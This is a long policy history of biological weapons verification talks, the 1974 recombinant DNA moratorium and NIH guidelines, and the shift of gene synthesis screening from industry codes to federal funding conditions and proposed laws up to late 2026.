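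PhRMA also wanted to make challenge inspections harder to start. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. PhRMA proposed that it should go ahead only if three-quarters voted for it. On a council of 41, eleven reluctant members could then block an inspection, instead of the 31 opponents needed under the chemical treaty.

The chemical industry's work influenced the biological talks. Klotz and colleagues, who included representatives of both PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, report that the draft protocol's rules on managed access were nearly identical to those in the chemical weapons treaty. They agreed that a site's own managers, not government officials, should decide what inspectors could see, but disagreed about visits without an accusation.

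### Who rejected the protocol

On July 25, 2001, the United States told the negotiators that it could not support the draft, and the talks collapsed. The United States called the comparison with the chemical treaty "seriously flawed" and argued that the approach did not suit biology. BioCentury's *Biowarfare protocol threatens U.S. industry* (2001) reported that the government feared for its biological defences and for the companies that inspectors would visit.

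Drug companies had helped shape the American position. PhRMA representatives pressed White House staff on the issue in September 1997, and in January 1998 the Clinton administration came out against random visits. But it also proposed clarification visits that a country could not refuse, and PhRMA disliked that proposal.

But parts of the government had similar views for their own reasons. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce had long argued for lighter inspections, partly to protect military secrets and biodefence work. Many Pentagon officials thought a ban on biological weapons was impossible to verify. The government also held a trial visit at one of its own sites, and the team concluded, in Brown's account, that it was "almost impossible" to show that a site was not doing illegal work.

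The 2001 decision also went further than the drug industry had asked. PhRMA had supported declarations and challenge inspections, but the government rejected a protocol that contained both and did not offer a narrower one. By then George W. Bush was president and Rumsfeld, who had urged the Senate to reject the chemical treaty, was secretary of defense. The industry's objections made rejection easier, but the new administration would probably have rejected the protocol without them.

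Even a willing administration might have failed. Tucker warned in 1998 that the poor relationship between the government and PhRMA could defeat the protocol in the Senate. Other countries also objected. Russia opposed random visits and wanted to change how the treaty defined a weapon, while China and Pakistan wanted tighter limits on what inspectors could see.

### Testing the explanations

Drug companies did not oppose all weapons inspections. PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization both supported ratifying the chemical treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. That treaty exempts plants that make ordinary organic chemicals by biological processes, so it barely affected drug companies' most sensitive work. The companies must therefore have resisted the biological protocol more because of what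 inspectors would see, and could conclude from it, than because they disliked arms control.

Inspectors can measure chemicals much more easily than microbes. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material, and inspectors can compare what a factory buys, makes and ships. A few kilograms of a biological agent may be enough for a weapon, and a company can grow it from a tiny sample. Brown's slides give a bacterium's weight as one picogram, a trillionth of a gram, and its doubling time as 15 minutes. With unlimited food and space, one cell would multiply into a kilogram of bacteria in about 12.5 hours. An inspector who measures what is in the freezer therefore learns little about what the site could produce by the next day.

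Whether growing a dangerous organism violates the biological treaty also depends on the purpose. The treaty allows peaceful uses, and a vaccine maker may grow the same organism as a weapons maker. Inspectors can still find evidence of a violation. In Iraq, UN inspectors found that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported nutrients for growing bacteria. However, the Security Council had imposed those inspections on a defeated country, and no company would have accepted their terms.

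This difficulty made secrets harder for drug companies to protect. A chemical company can cover its equipment and still let inspectors test for a banned substance. During the American trial visit at a biological site, inspectors became more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even when their hosts offered other evidence. A drug company that protected its secrets could therefore look more suspicious after an inspection than before it.

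Drug firms' trade secrets were probably worth more than chemical firms'. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that produces human insulin were worth over $1 billion. A competitor who stole a sample of such a microbe could also grow more of it, whereas a stolen sample of a chemical would give only clues about how to make it.

But chemical companies had valuable secrets too, and they supported the treaty before they were sure of keeping them. In January 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who led the industry's work on the treaty, said that many manufacturers had accepted that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber told the Senate in 1997 that later changes to the text had solved the problem. Carpenter's remark suggests that by 1989 companies thought the treaty was worth losing some secrets.

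That benefit may have been a better reputation. The press had linked chemical companies to the weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya, so honest companies could use inspections to clear their names. Drug companies had faced no similar scandal, and an inspection might create one. Bailey told the Senate about Russian inspectors who left an American drug plant and announced to reporters, in Russian, that the company was involved in making biological weapons. No American newspaper picked up the story, but PhRMA feared this kind of publicity.

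Trade losses explain less of the difference between the two industries. The chemical treaty's ban on trade with non-members gave chemical exporters a reason to lobby in 1997, but the sums were small and the industry had supported the treaty for years. Negotiators in the biological talks had not agreed on any comparable penalty by 1998. India proposed limiting trade only with countries outside the protocol, but it also wanted to replace the Australia Group's controls, which Western governments refused to give up.

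The chemical industry benefited from early involvement, having advised negotiators for more than a decade. White House staff largely excluded PhRMA until 1997 and did not consult it on the January 1998 proposals. Yet PhRMA had a real say by 2000 and still opposed visits. CSIS, a Washington research institute, later invited more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the drug industry to draw up plans for trial inspections, and they did so. CSIS cited the chemical industry as a model. Some industry experts evidently thought workable inspections were possible if they could help design them.

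Two cases are too few to show how much each explanation contributed. The difficulty of measurement seems the most important, because it made visits less useful to governments and riskier for companies. Reputation comes next, since it best explains why chemical companies accepted inspections when they still expected to lose secrets.

### Codes of conduct for scientists

After rejecting the protocol, the United States proposed measures that each country could take by itself, including a code of ethical conduct for scientists who work with dangerous organisms. Members of the biological treaty discussed such codes at their 2005 meetings, and scientific academies published principles for them.

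The best-known recent version is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021. Researchers at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University wrote them with the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. The ten principles cover matters such as training, research oversight, and care in publishing results that others could misuse. Institutions can adapt them to their own codes, but no one has to use them.

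Codes of this kind may prevent careless work or encourage a scientist to report a suspicious colleague. They cannot fill the gap that the protocol left, because they do not let one country check what another is doing, and they would be unlikely to stop a government with a secret weapons programme.

It is harder to say whether the codes prolonged the gap. They gave governments something to agree on while verification was off the agenda, which may have reduced the pressure to return to verification. But the United States had already rejected the protocol, for reasons that did not involve codes. Governments can also pursue codes and verification at the same time, as they have since 2022.

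Even a mention of the Tianjin guidelines is now contentious. When diplomats discussed a draft report in August 2026, the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned the guidelines, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran wanted members to "take note" of them. China, which had earlier wanted members to "endorse" them, would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

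### The working group in late 2026

That draft report comes from a working group that the treaty's members set up in 2022 to strengthen the convention, including its provisions on compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block a decision. It failed to finish its report in December 2025, as CBW Events (2025) recorded, and met twice more in 2026.

By February 2026, members broadly agreed that the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, should create a new group on compliance and verification that is open to every member. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes disputes over what the group should discuss. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the treaty's core bans, while many others wanted a wider scope, which for some included the promise to share biotechnology for peaceful purposes. Countries also disagreed over whether to describe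 possible verification measures as "legally-binding".

By the end of August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft, including most of the list of verification topics. That figure overstates their progress, because no country is committed to any paragraph until every country accepts the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

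The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026, giving delegates five working days to finish the report. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If the delegates finish the report, governments can begin discussions in 2027 on how to check compliance, more than fifty years after the ban took effect.

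## Why did the recombinant DNA moratorium lead to funding rules and not to a treaty?

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop two kinds of experiment until scientists understood the dangers better. This went further than a code of conduct, which commits scientists only to taking care as they work. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies it each time it divides and can sometimes make the protein that the added gene encodes.

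Scientists complied with the moratorium. Within two years the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had turned their safety plan into official guidelines. But the guidelines bound only laboratories that took federal money. Congress failed to extend them to companies, and governments never negotiated a treaty on safety in recombinant DNA laboratories.

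### The pause of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already postponed an experiment in his own laboratory in the autumn of 1971, after a microbiologist telephoned him to object. His student Janet Mertz had planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson became director of the NIH in 1975, so he knew many of the people involved but was also defending his own record.

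A newly discovered enzyme soon made the technique much easier. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used it to join antibiotic-resistance genes and copy them in *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a conference that June, participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published a letter the following summer. The signers asked scientists to postpone experiments that would:

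- give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, or to DNA from other viruses.

They also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines and called for an international meeting of scientists in early 1975, but they did not ask for a law or a treaty.

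The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can mean only that no breach came to light. There is some direct evidence of compliance, because Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun. The pause was easier to follow than a general ban because it lasted about seven months and left most work with animal genes to scientists' own judgement.

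Some people lost out by holding back. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Mertz gave up her experiment while Cohen, Boyer and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, became the first to copy animal genes in bacteria, using frog DNA because it seemed safer. Stanford's patent on the technique later named neither Mertz nor Morrow as an inventor.

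No government seems to have been preparing to regulate the research in 1974, so fear of a law does not explain the pause, though it may explain DuPont's promise on CFCs a year later.

### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, made agreement easier by promoting the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend only on the building.

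On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up setting the rules. Fredrickson reports that these warnings made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement themselves. The prospect of liability and outside rules thus helped produce the agreement that ended the pause, though it had not caused the pause.

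The next day, Berg called a vote on a provisional statement that most work should resume, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Four or five people opposed it, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Cohen, who objected to approving a text without seeing the final wording. The new NIH advisory committee met a day later and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

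Full guidelines took another sixteen months, and Fredrickson issued them on June 23, 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to a level of physical containment. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four:

- P1 was the standard of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain procedures.
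- P3 required air to flow into the laboratory, so that germs would not drift out.
- P4 confined all work to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through built-in gloves.

Each experiment also had a level of biological containment. The lowest, EK1, used a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. For EK2, scientists altered the strain so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests, such as feeding the bacteria to animals.

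In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, former NIH director Fredrickson stresses that guidelines have less legal force than regulations. He issued the NIH guidelines before finishing the environmental review that federal law might have required, because scientists were becoming less committed to the Asilomar agreements and some communities were threatening to ban the research.

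The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, which was a serious threat to a university scientist. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation. The penalties affected his existing grants and, for three years, his ability to win new ones. A company that had never applied for a grant did not face this threat.

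### The bills of 1977 and 1978

The scientists' warning had helped create demand for a law. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers ran alarming headlines after Asilomar, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing two months later. This fits Dana and Nadler's suggestion that a voluntary step can alert people to a problem they had not considered.

Local governments acted first. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci campaigned to ban recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In summer 1976 the city council halted work at the P3 and P4 levels and appointed a group of residents to study the matter. The group included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under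 the NIH guidelines with a few extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977. By 1983 five other towns and cities, New York State and Maryland had passed similar rules, so the scientists' own safety plan was binding law in all these places.

A committee of federal agencies recommended a national law to cover companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977. Kennedy's bill would have created a commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Cook-Deegan recalls in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that by March people thought some law was inevitable and were debating only what it should contain.

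Those debating the law hardly disagreed about the safety standards. Zimmerman, a House staff member who worked on the legislation, writes in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that all sides expected it to use the standards in the NIH guidelines.

The hardest dispute was over whether federal rules should override local ones. Universities wanted a single national standard, so that cities like Cambridge could not impose stricter rules. Kennedy and environmental groups wanted to leave local governments free to do so. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* in June 1978 that Harvard and two other universities had formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Harvard withdrew its support for a House bill when an amendment weakened the bill's override of local rules.

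Meanwhile, scientists' fears were fading. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that adding recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. In *Legislative the Laboratories*, Sullivan noted the irony that some of those who had first raised the alarm were now working to block the strictest proposals.

In early 1978 House leaders tried a simpler bill. It would have applied the NIH's safety standards to everyone for two years, with inspections and fines of $5,000. Fredrickson called it "the most promising solution yet proposed". According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, this bill and Kennedy's both cleared their committees, but neither reached a vote in the full House or Senate.

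Zimmerman blamed Congress's failure to pass a law on the many amendments about procedure and on scientists' poor understanding of administrative law. Fredrickson gives more weight to scientists' appeals to Congress. Their lobbying probably mattered, but influential people on both sides of the override dispute also preferred no law to the wrong one.

The guidelines had also left less for a law to add. Federal grants paid for most of the research, so the guidelines already covered it, and a law would mainly have affected companies, whose work was just beginning. The guidelines therefore probably helped to prevent a law, much as voluntary cuts do in Maxwell and colleagues' model. But Fredrickson had supported the 1978 bill, so the guidelines were not simply a strategy to avoid legislation.

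### Companies join voluntarily

In January 1980 the NIH added to the guidelines a section for companies that wanted to comply voluntarily. A company could register experiments, seek advice and have the NIH check the membership of its safety committee. The NIH agreed to protect companies' trade secrets. That month a senator introduced a bill that would have required companies to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it.

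Companies such as Eli Lilly and Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, submitted proposals for large-scale production. The NIH approved plans to make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon in volumes above ten litres, which required special permission under the guidelines. By 1983, 51 companies had registered safety committees. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many companies were doing the research, and a registered committee does not prove that a laboratory followed the rules. Johnson reported in 1982 that most companies had decided to comply.

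Companies had practical reasons to follow the guidelines. A company needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine, and the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had asked regulators to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private research. Companies may also have worried that a scandal would revive the bills in Congress.

Compliance became easier as the NIH relaxed its requirements. In July 1981 it exempted most experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed that year that the guidelines become voluntary for everyone. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

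### Did self-governance work?

Supporters of self-governance can point to a good safety record. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that caution was reasonable given what people knew in 1975, and estimates that it delayed research by two or three years at most.

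Guidelines were also easier to relax than a statute would have been, although the first revision took until the end of 1978 because the original guidelines included no procedure for changing them.

But a good safety record is weak evidence that scientists can control a dangerous technology by themselves. If the experiments were never very dangerous, they would have been safe under almost any rules. A better test is whether scientists obeyed the rules when the rules got in their way, and the evidence on this is mixed.

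In early 1977 Axel Ullrich and his colleagues at UCSF were racing to copy the rat insulin gene. They used carrier DNA that the advisory committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan describes the violation as inadvertent and writes that the team learned of it on March 1. Yi dates the discovery to February 4 and reports that the team kept working with the bacteria afterwards. The team destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the experiment with certified material, but the laboratory's leaders did not mention the breach when they announced their success in May. At Harvard, the NIH learned of another alleged violation only because a local citizen complained. Investigators found that the scientist had essentially followed the guidelines but lacked approval for his experiments.

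The guidelines changed some behaviour. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one, so Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial gene, which avoided the restrictions. Yi argues that without Asilomar, a different group might have been the first to make human insulin.

Critics also object to how few people made the decisions. Yi cites historians who think Asilomar reduced a social question to a technical one. At the opening session, Baltimore asked participants to leave aside the genetic engineering of people and military uses of the technique. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but did not invite him. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, wrote to the meeting asking it to continue the moratorium until the public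 had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

Yi adds that some of the scientists had a financial stake. Cohen reported the technique to Stanford's licensing office as an invention on June 24, 1974, about a month before *Science* published the letter he and Boyer signed. Stanford applied for a patent in November, close to the legal deadline. The moratorium was in effect at the time, but the application did not break it because it covered only experiments. Berg knew about the application, but most other scientists in the field learned of it only after Asilomar.

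Cohen later defended the patent as a safety measure, because Stanford could require companies that licensed the technique to follow the NIH guidelines. Such licenses might have extended the guidelines to private industry without a law, but Yi finds little evidence that they effectively controlled how companies used the technique.

The charge that scientists excluded the public is strongest for 1975. The advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists. By the end of 1978 it had 25, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Two years of hearings and local disputes, along with pressure from Califano, brought about this change. The claim that scientists prevented legislation is only partly right, since Harvard lobbied hard for a federal law on its own terms.

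### Why governments did not negotiate a treaty

Asilomar was an international meeting, but nobody there represented a government. Berg had chosen the participants for their expertise, and they could promise only to restrain themselves and advise others. The obvious next step was to ask the national agencies that funded their work to adopt the plan.

Governments also needed each other's cooperation less than they did over CFCs. A laboratory accident might have started an epidemic that crossed borders, but each country could reduce the risk in its own laboratories, and most of the research took place in a few rich countries. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and by the end of 1978 the United States was already relaxing its guidelines. Walters notes that other industrialised countries did so at roughly the same time.

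A US law might have created more demand for a treaty, by the route DeSombre describes. But Congress never passed one binding American biotechnology companies, so they had no legal burden that they would want foreign competitors to share.

A treaty already covered the most alarming use of recombinant DNA. In June 1982 the NIH advisory committee decided not to add a ban on using the technique for weapons, because it considered the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention broad enough.

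### Later laws in Britain, Europe and beyond

Britain imposed binding rules on companies much sooner than the United States did. After Berg's letter, British officials set up a working party, which reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. It concluded that the benefits were large and that proper containment could control the risks. From August 1978, regulations required anyone planning recombinant DNA work, including companies, to notify the Health and Safety Executive and an advisory group.

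British ministers could make this rule without a new act of Parliament because a general workplace safety law had given them the power in 1974. American officials considered using a public health law meant for infectious diseases for the same purpose, but department lawyers advised that the health secretary might exceed his authority. Scientists in both countries had observed the same pause, so the powers their governments already held probably explain much of the difference in how they responded.

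The European Community considered a binding directive in the late 1970s but settled for a recommendation in 1982. It adopted two directives in April 1990, when companies were preparing products for sale and some member states had begun to pass their own laws. One directive required laboratories and factories using modified microorganisms to assess the risk, notify the authorities and choose suitable containment. The other required official consent before anyone released a modified organism into the environment or put it on the market.

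The first directive derives partly from Asilomar, since it matches containment to risk in much the same way. The influence was indirect, because European laboratories had already used such methods for about fifteen years. The second directive deals with deliberate release, which the original NIH guidelines had prohibited. Both also served to keep differing national rules from dividing the European market.

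The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in January 2000, is the closest thing to a global treaty on recombinant DNA. The importing country must receive notice and consent before the first shipment of a living modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. It may refuse even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain. The procedure resembles prior informed consent under the Rotterdam Convention. The protocol took effect in 2003 and has more than 170 parties, but the United States is not one of them.

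Asilomar had little influence on the Cartagena Protocol. The protocol exempts organisms intended for contained use from its main procedure, and Asilomar was about containment. Governments negotiated the protocol under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, largely because developing countries worried about imports of modified crops. Those countries would probably have wanted such a treaty even if the 1974 moratorium had never happened.

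### Recent calls for restraint

About 300 people, including biologists, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. They discussed a much wider range of issues than the original participants had. Groups of participants issued separate recommendations rather than one set of safety rules for funders to adopt.

One of the issues was "mirror life". Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards such organisms, warned of the danger in *Science*. They urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to support the work, unless new evidence showed it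 would be safe. Nobody had made one, so researchers had less to give up by stopping than an established industry would have had. By late 2026 governments had not adopted a treaty on mirror organisms.

Scientists have also called for a halt to heritable genome editing, which makes changes to a person's DNA that their children can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Berg and other scientists called for a global moratorium in March 2019, and three cell and gene therapy organisations proposed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025.

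Some binding rules on heritable changes are much older than these calls. Cook-Deegan contrasts Germany, which made such changes a crime, with the United States, where the NIH committee declined to consider proposals "at present". A 1997 Council of Europe convention bans heritable changes in the countries that have ratified it. Since December 2015 the US Congress has used yearly spending laws to stop the FDA from considering applications for such work, another control that depends on federal money. China amended its criminal law after the scandal over He's experiment. No worldwide treaty had followed by late 2026.

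Flu researchers acted more like the scientists of 1974. In January 2012 they paused experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and they resumed about a year later. The US government suspended funding for similar work in 2014, then replaced the suspension in 2017 with a special review of grant proposals. That review did not cover privately funded laboratories. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to develop a strategy for dangerous research that had no federal funding, and to propose legislation where they lacked the authority to act. In 1977 the committee of federal agencies had recommended a law to close the same kind of gap.

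## Are gene synthesis companies' screening codes becoming law?

The biologists who paused their work in 1974 were joining pieces of DNA taken from living things. Today a researcher can send a gene synthesis company a DNA sequence as a text file and receive the DNA by post. These companies sell short strands called oligonucleotides and pieces as long as a gene or longer. Most orders come from drug companies, universities and contract laboratories, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Some manufacturers also sell benchtop synthesizers, which laboratories can use to make their own DNA.

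In 2002 scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which suggested that a terrorist might obtain a virus without having a sample of it. Many companies therefore screen their orders. They check that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the DNA, and they compare the order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A match does not prove bad intent, because vaccine researchers need such material and harmless organisms share DNA with dangerous relatives, so someone usually has to review flagged orders.

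### Two codes in 2009

Blue Heron Biotech was one of the first companies to screen, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to produce smallpox virus without authorisation, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The law covered any virus with more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Companies feared that an innocent order could make them accomplices to a felony, which gave them a legal reason to act together. In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that it had bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier.

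Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium that summer to prevent misuse and to lobby for clear, sensible regulation before anything went wrong. Part of the industry therefore wanted regulation before it had a common code. *Double-Edged DNA*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts that the consortium worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, which was ready in October 2007, but that the group relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

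Five German companies founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) and began to draft a code of conduct. Software would compare each order with GenBank, the NIH's public database of DNA sequences, and a human expert would assess any worrying match. If the expert confirmed a risk, the company would fill the order only for a legitimate customer with a benevolent purpose. The drafters hoped that governments would base later regulations on the code, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*.

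Having experts screen orders was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In July 2009 two of the largest producers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed a cheaper method in which a computer would check orders against a prepared list of dangerous sequences, with no human review. Critics objected that this was weaker than what many companies already did, and the two producers had withdrawn the plan by September.

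Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to write the IASB code. In Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, he predicted that the "standards war" would end if enough companies joined his side. The stricter method had an advantage because many companies already paid for expert review and would have had to justify switching to a weaker method. Government plans probably helped too. US officials had been working on guidance since 2007, so a company that adopted a weak code might soon have had to replace it.

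The IASB finished its code on November 3, 2009. Sixteen days later, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in launching a separate group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The IGSC's protocol closely resembled the IASB's and included expert review, so GeneArt and DNA2.0 had given up their cheaper method, though they kept control of their own standard.

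### What the consortium requires and whom it covers

The 2009 protocol committed IGSC members to:

- compare every order with a database of regulated pathogens and at least one general database;
- have an expert review each match and then accept the order, investigate the customer further, or refuse;
- collect customers' contact details, check their names against national lists, and ask what they planned to do with any sequence under legal control;
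- keep records for eight years.

At first each company used its own pathogen database. By the second version of its screening code, in November 2017, the IGSC had built a shared database, which it promised to update every year. Members also agreed to supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to "bona fide" laboratories doing legitimate research. A revision in May 2020 recommended screening pools of oligonucleotides, and a third version followed in 2024.

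The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's five founders represented about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to its *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* later gives the same share for a larger membership. Both figures are the consortium's own, and they measure capacity rather than the number of companies, which matters because a criminal needs only one willing supplier. If, hypothetically, ten large companies had 80% of the capacity and forty small ones shared the rest, a consortium of only the ten could truthfully claim 80% while four in five companies remained outside it.

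Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, therefore measures progress by the share of companies that screen. By 2030, it wants more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines for making it to screen both orders and customers (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

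### From advice to a condition of funding

A US biosecurity advisory board recommended compulsory screening standards in December 2006, before either code existed. It also proposed that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that complied. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, which was easier to update and needed no new regulatory agency.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft of this guidance eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol, and the final text in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls it the world's first national guidance of its kind. HHS took the industry's protocols into account when writing it, and the IGSC then adjusted its protocol to fit the guidance. The codes clearly influenced the content of public policy, but the idea of making screening compulsory did not come from them.

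The codes may have delayed a mandate. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organisation, found that companies widely followed the guidance, which gave officials little reason to hurry. However, officials had chosen a voluntary approach for their own reasons before the codes were finished. Some of the delay was also procedural, as the government began a review of the guidance in 2018, let it lapse, and started again in 2020.

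Two technical developments made screening more urgent. In 2018 Canadian scientists published a way to build horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Officials later began to worry that AI could help people design or make dangerous organisms. HHS issued broader guidance in 2023. That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to publish its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.

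According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, recipients of federal money for life sciences research had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. For example, Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is a short statement that the company complies and will report any change.

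President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which put the gene synthesis screening framework's standing in doubt. In a May 5 order on dangerous research, he told agencies to revise or replace the framework. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, urged the White House to ask Congress to write the framework's funding conditions into law.

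The replacement was 15 months late. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening, which takes full effect in October 2027. Its main changes, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, are these:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening systems, so suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves.
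- Suppliers must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through a system that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years.
- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Researchers who buy elsewhere can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

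Like the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, this policy depends on federal grants. But it reaches further into industry, because a company that has never applied for a grant must still screen if it wants to sell to grant recipients. Those customers could make up a large share of the market. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the government funds 75% of life sciences research in the United States, although grant recipients may account for a smaller share of DNA sales because drug companies buy so much.

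Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's story. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time, with no guarantee of enough money. Because this is executive policy, a later president could change it without Congress's approval.

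### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which Mehta and Hopkins describe as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants the sponsors to merge them and hopes that the next Congress will pass the result early in its term.

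Elsewhere, governments have mostly issued advice or are still debating bills. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act goes furthest. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the European Union to screen. Member states would audit these businesses, and fines could reach 5% of worldwide annual revenue. New Zealand's bill has stalled because of a dispute over its rules on genetically modified organisms. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

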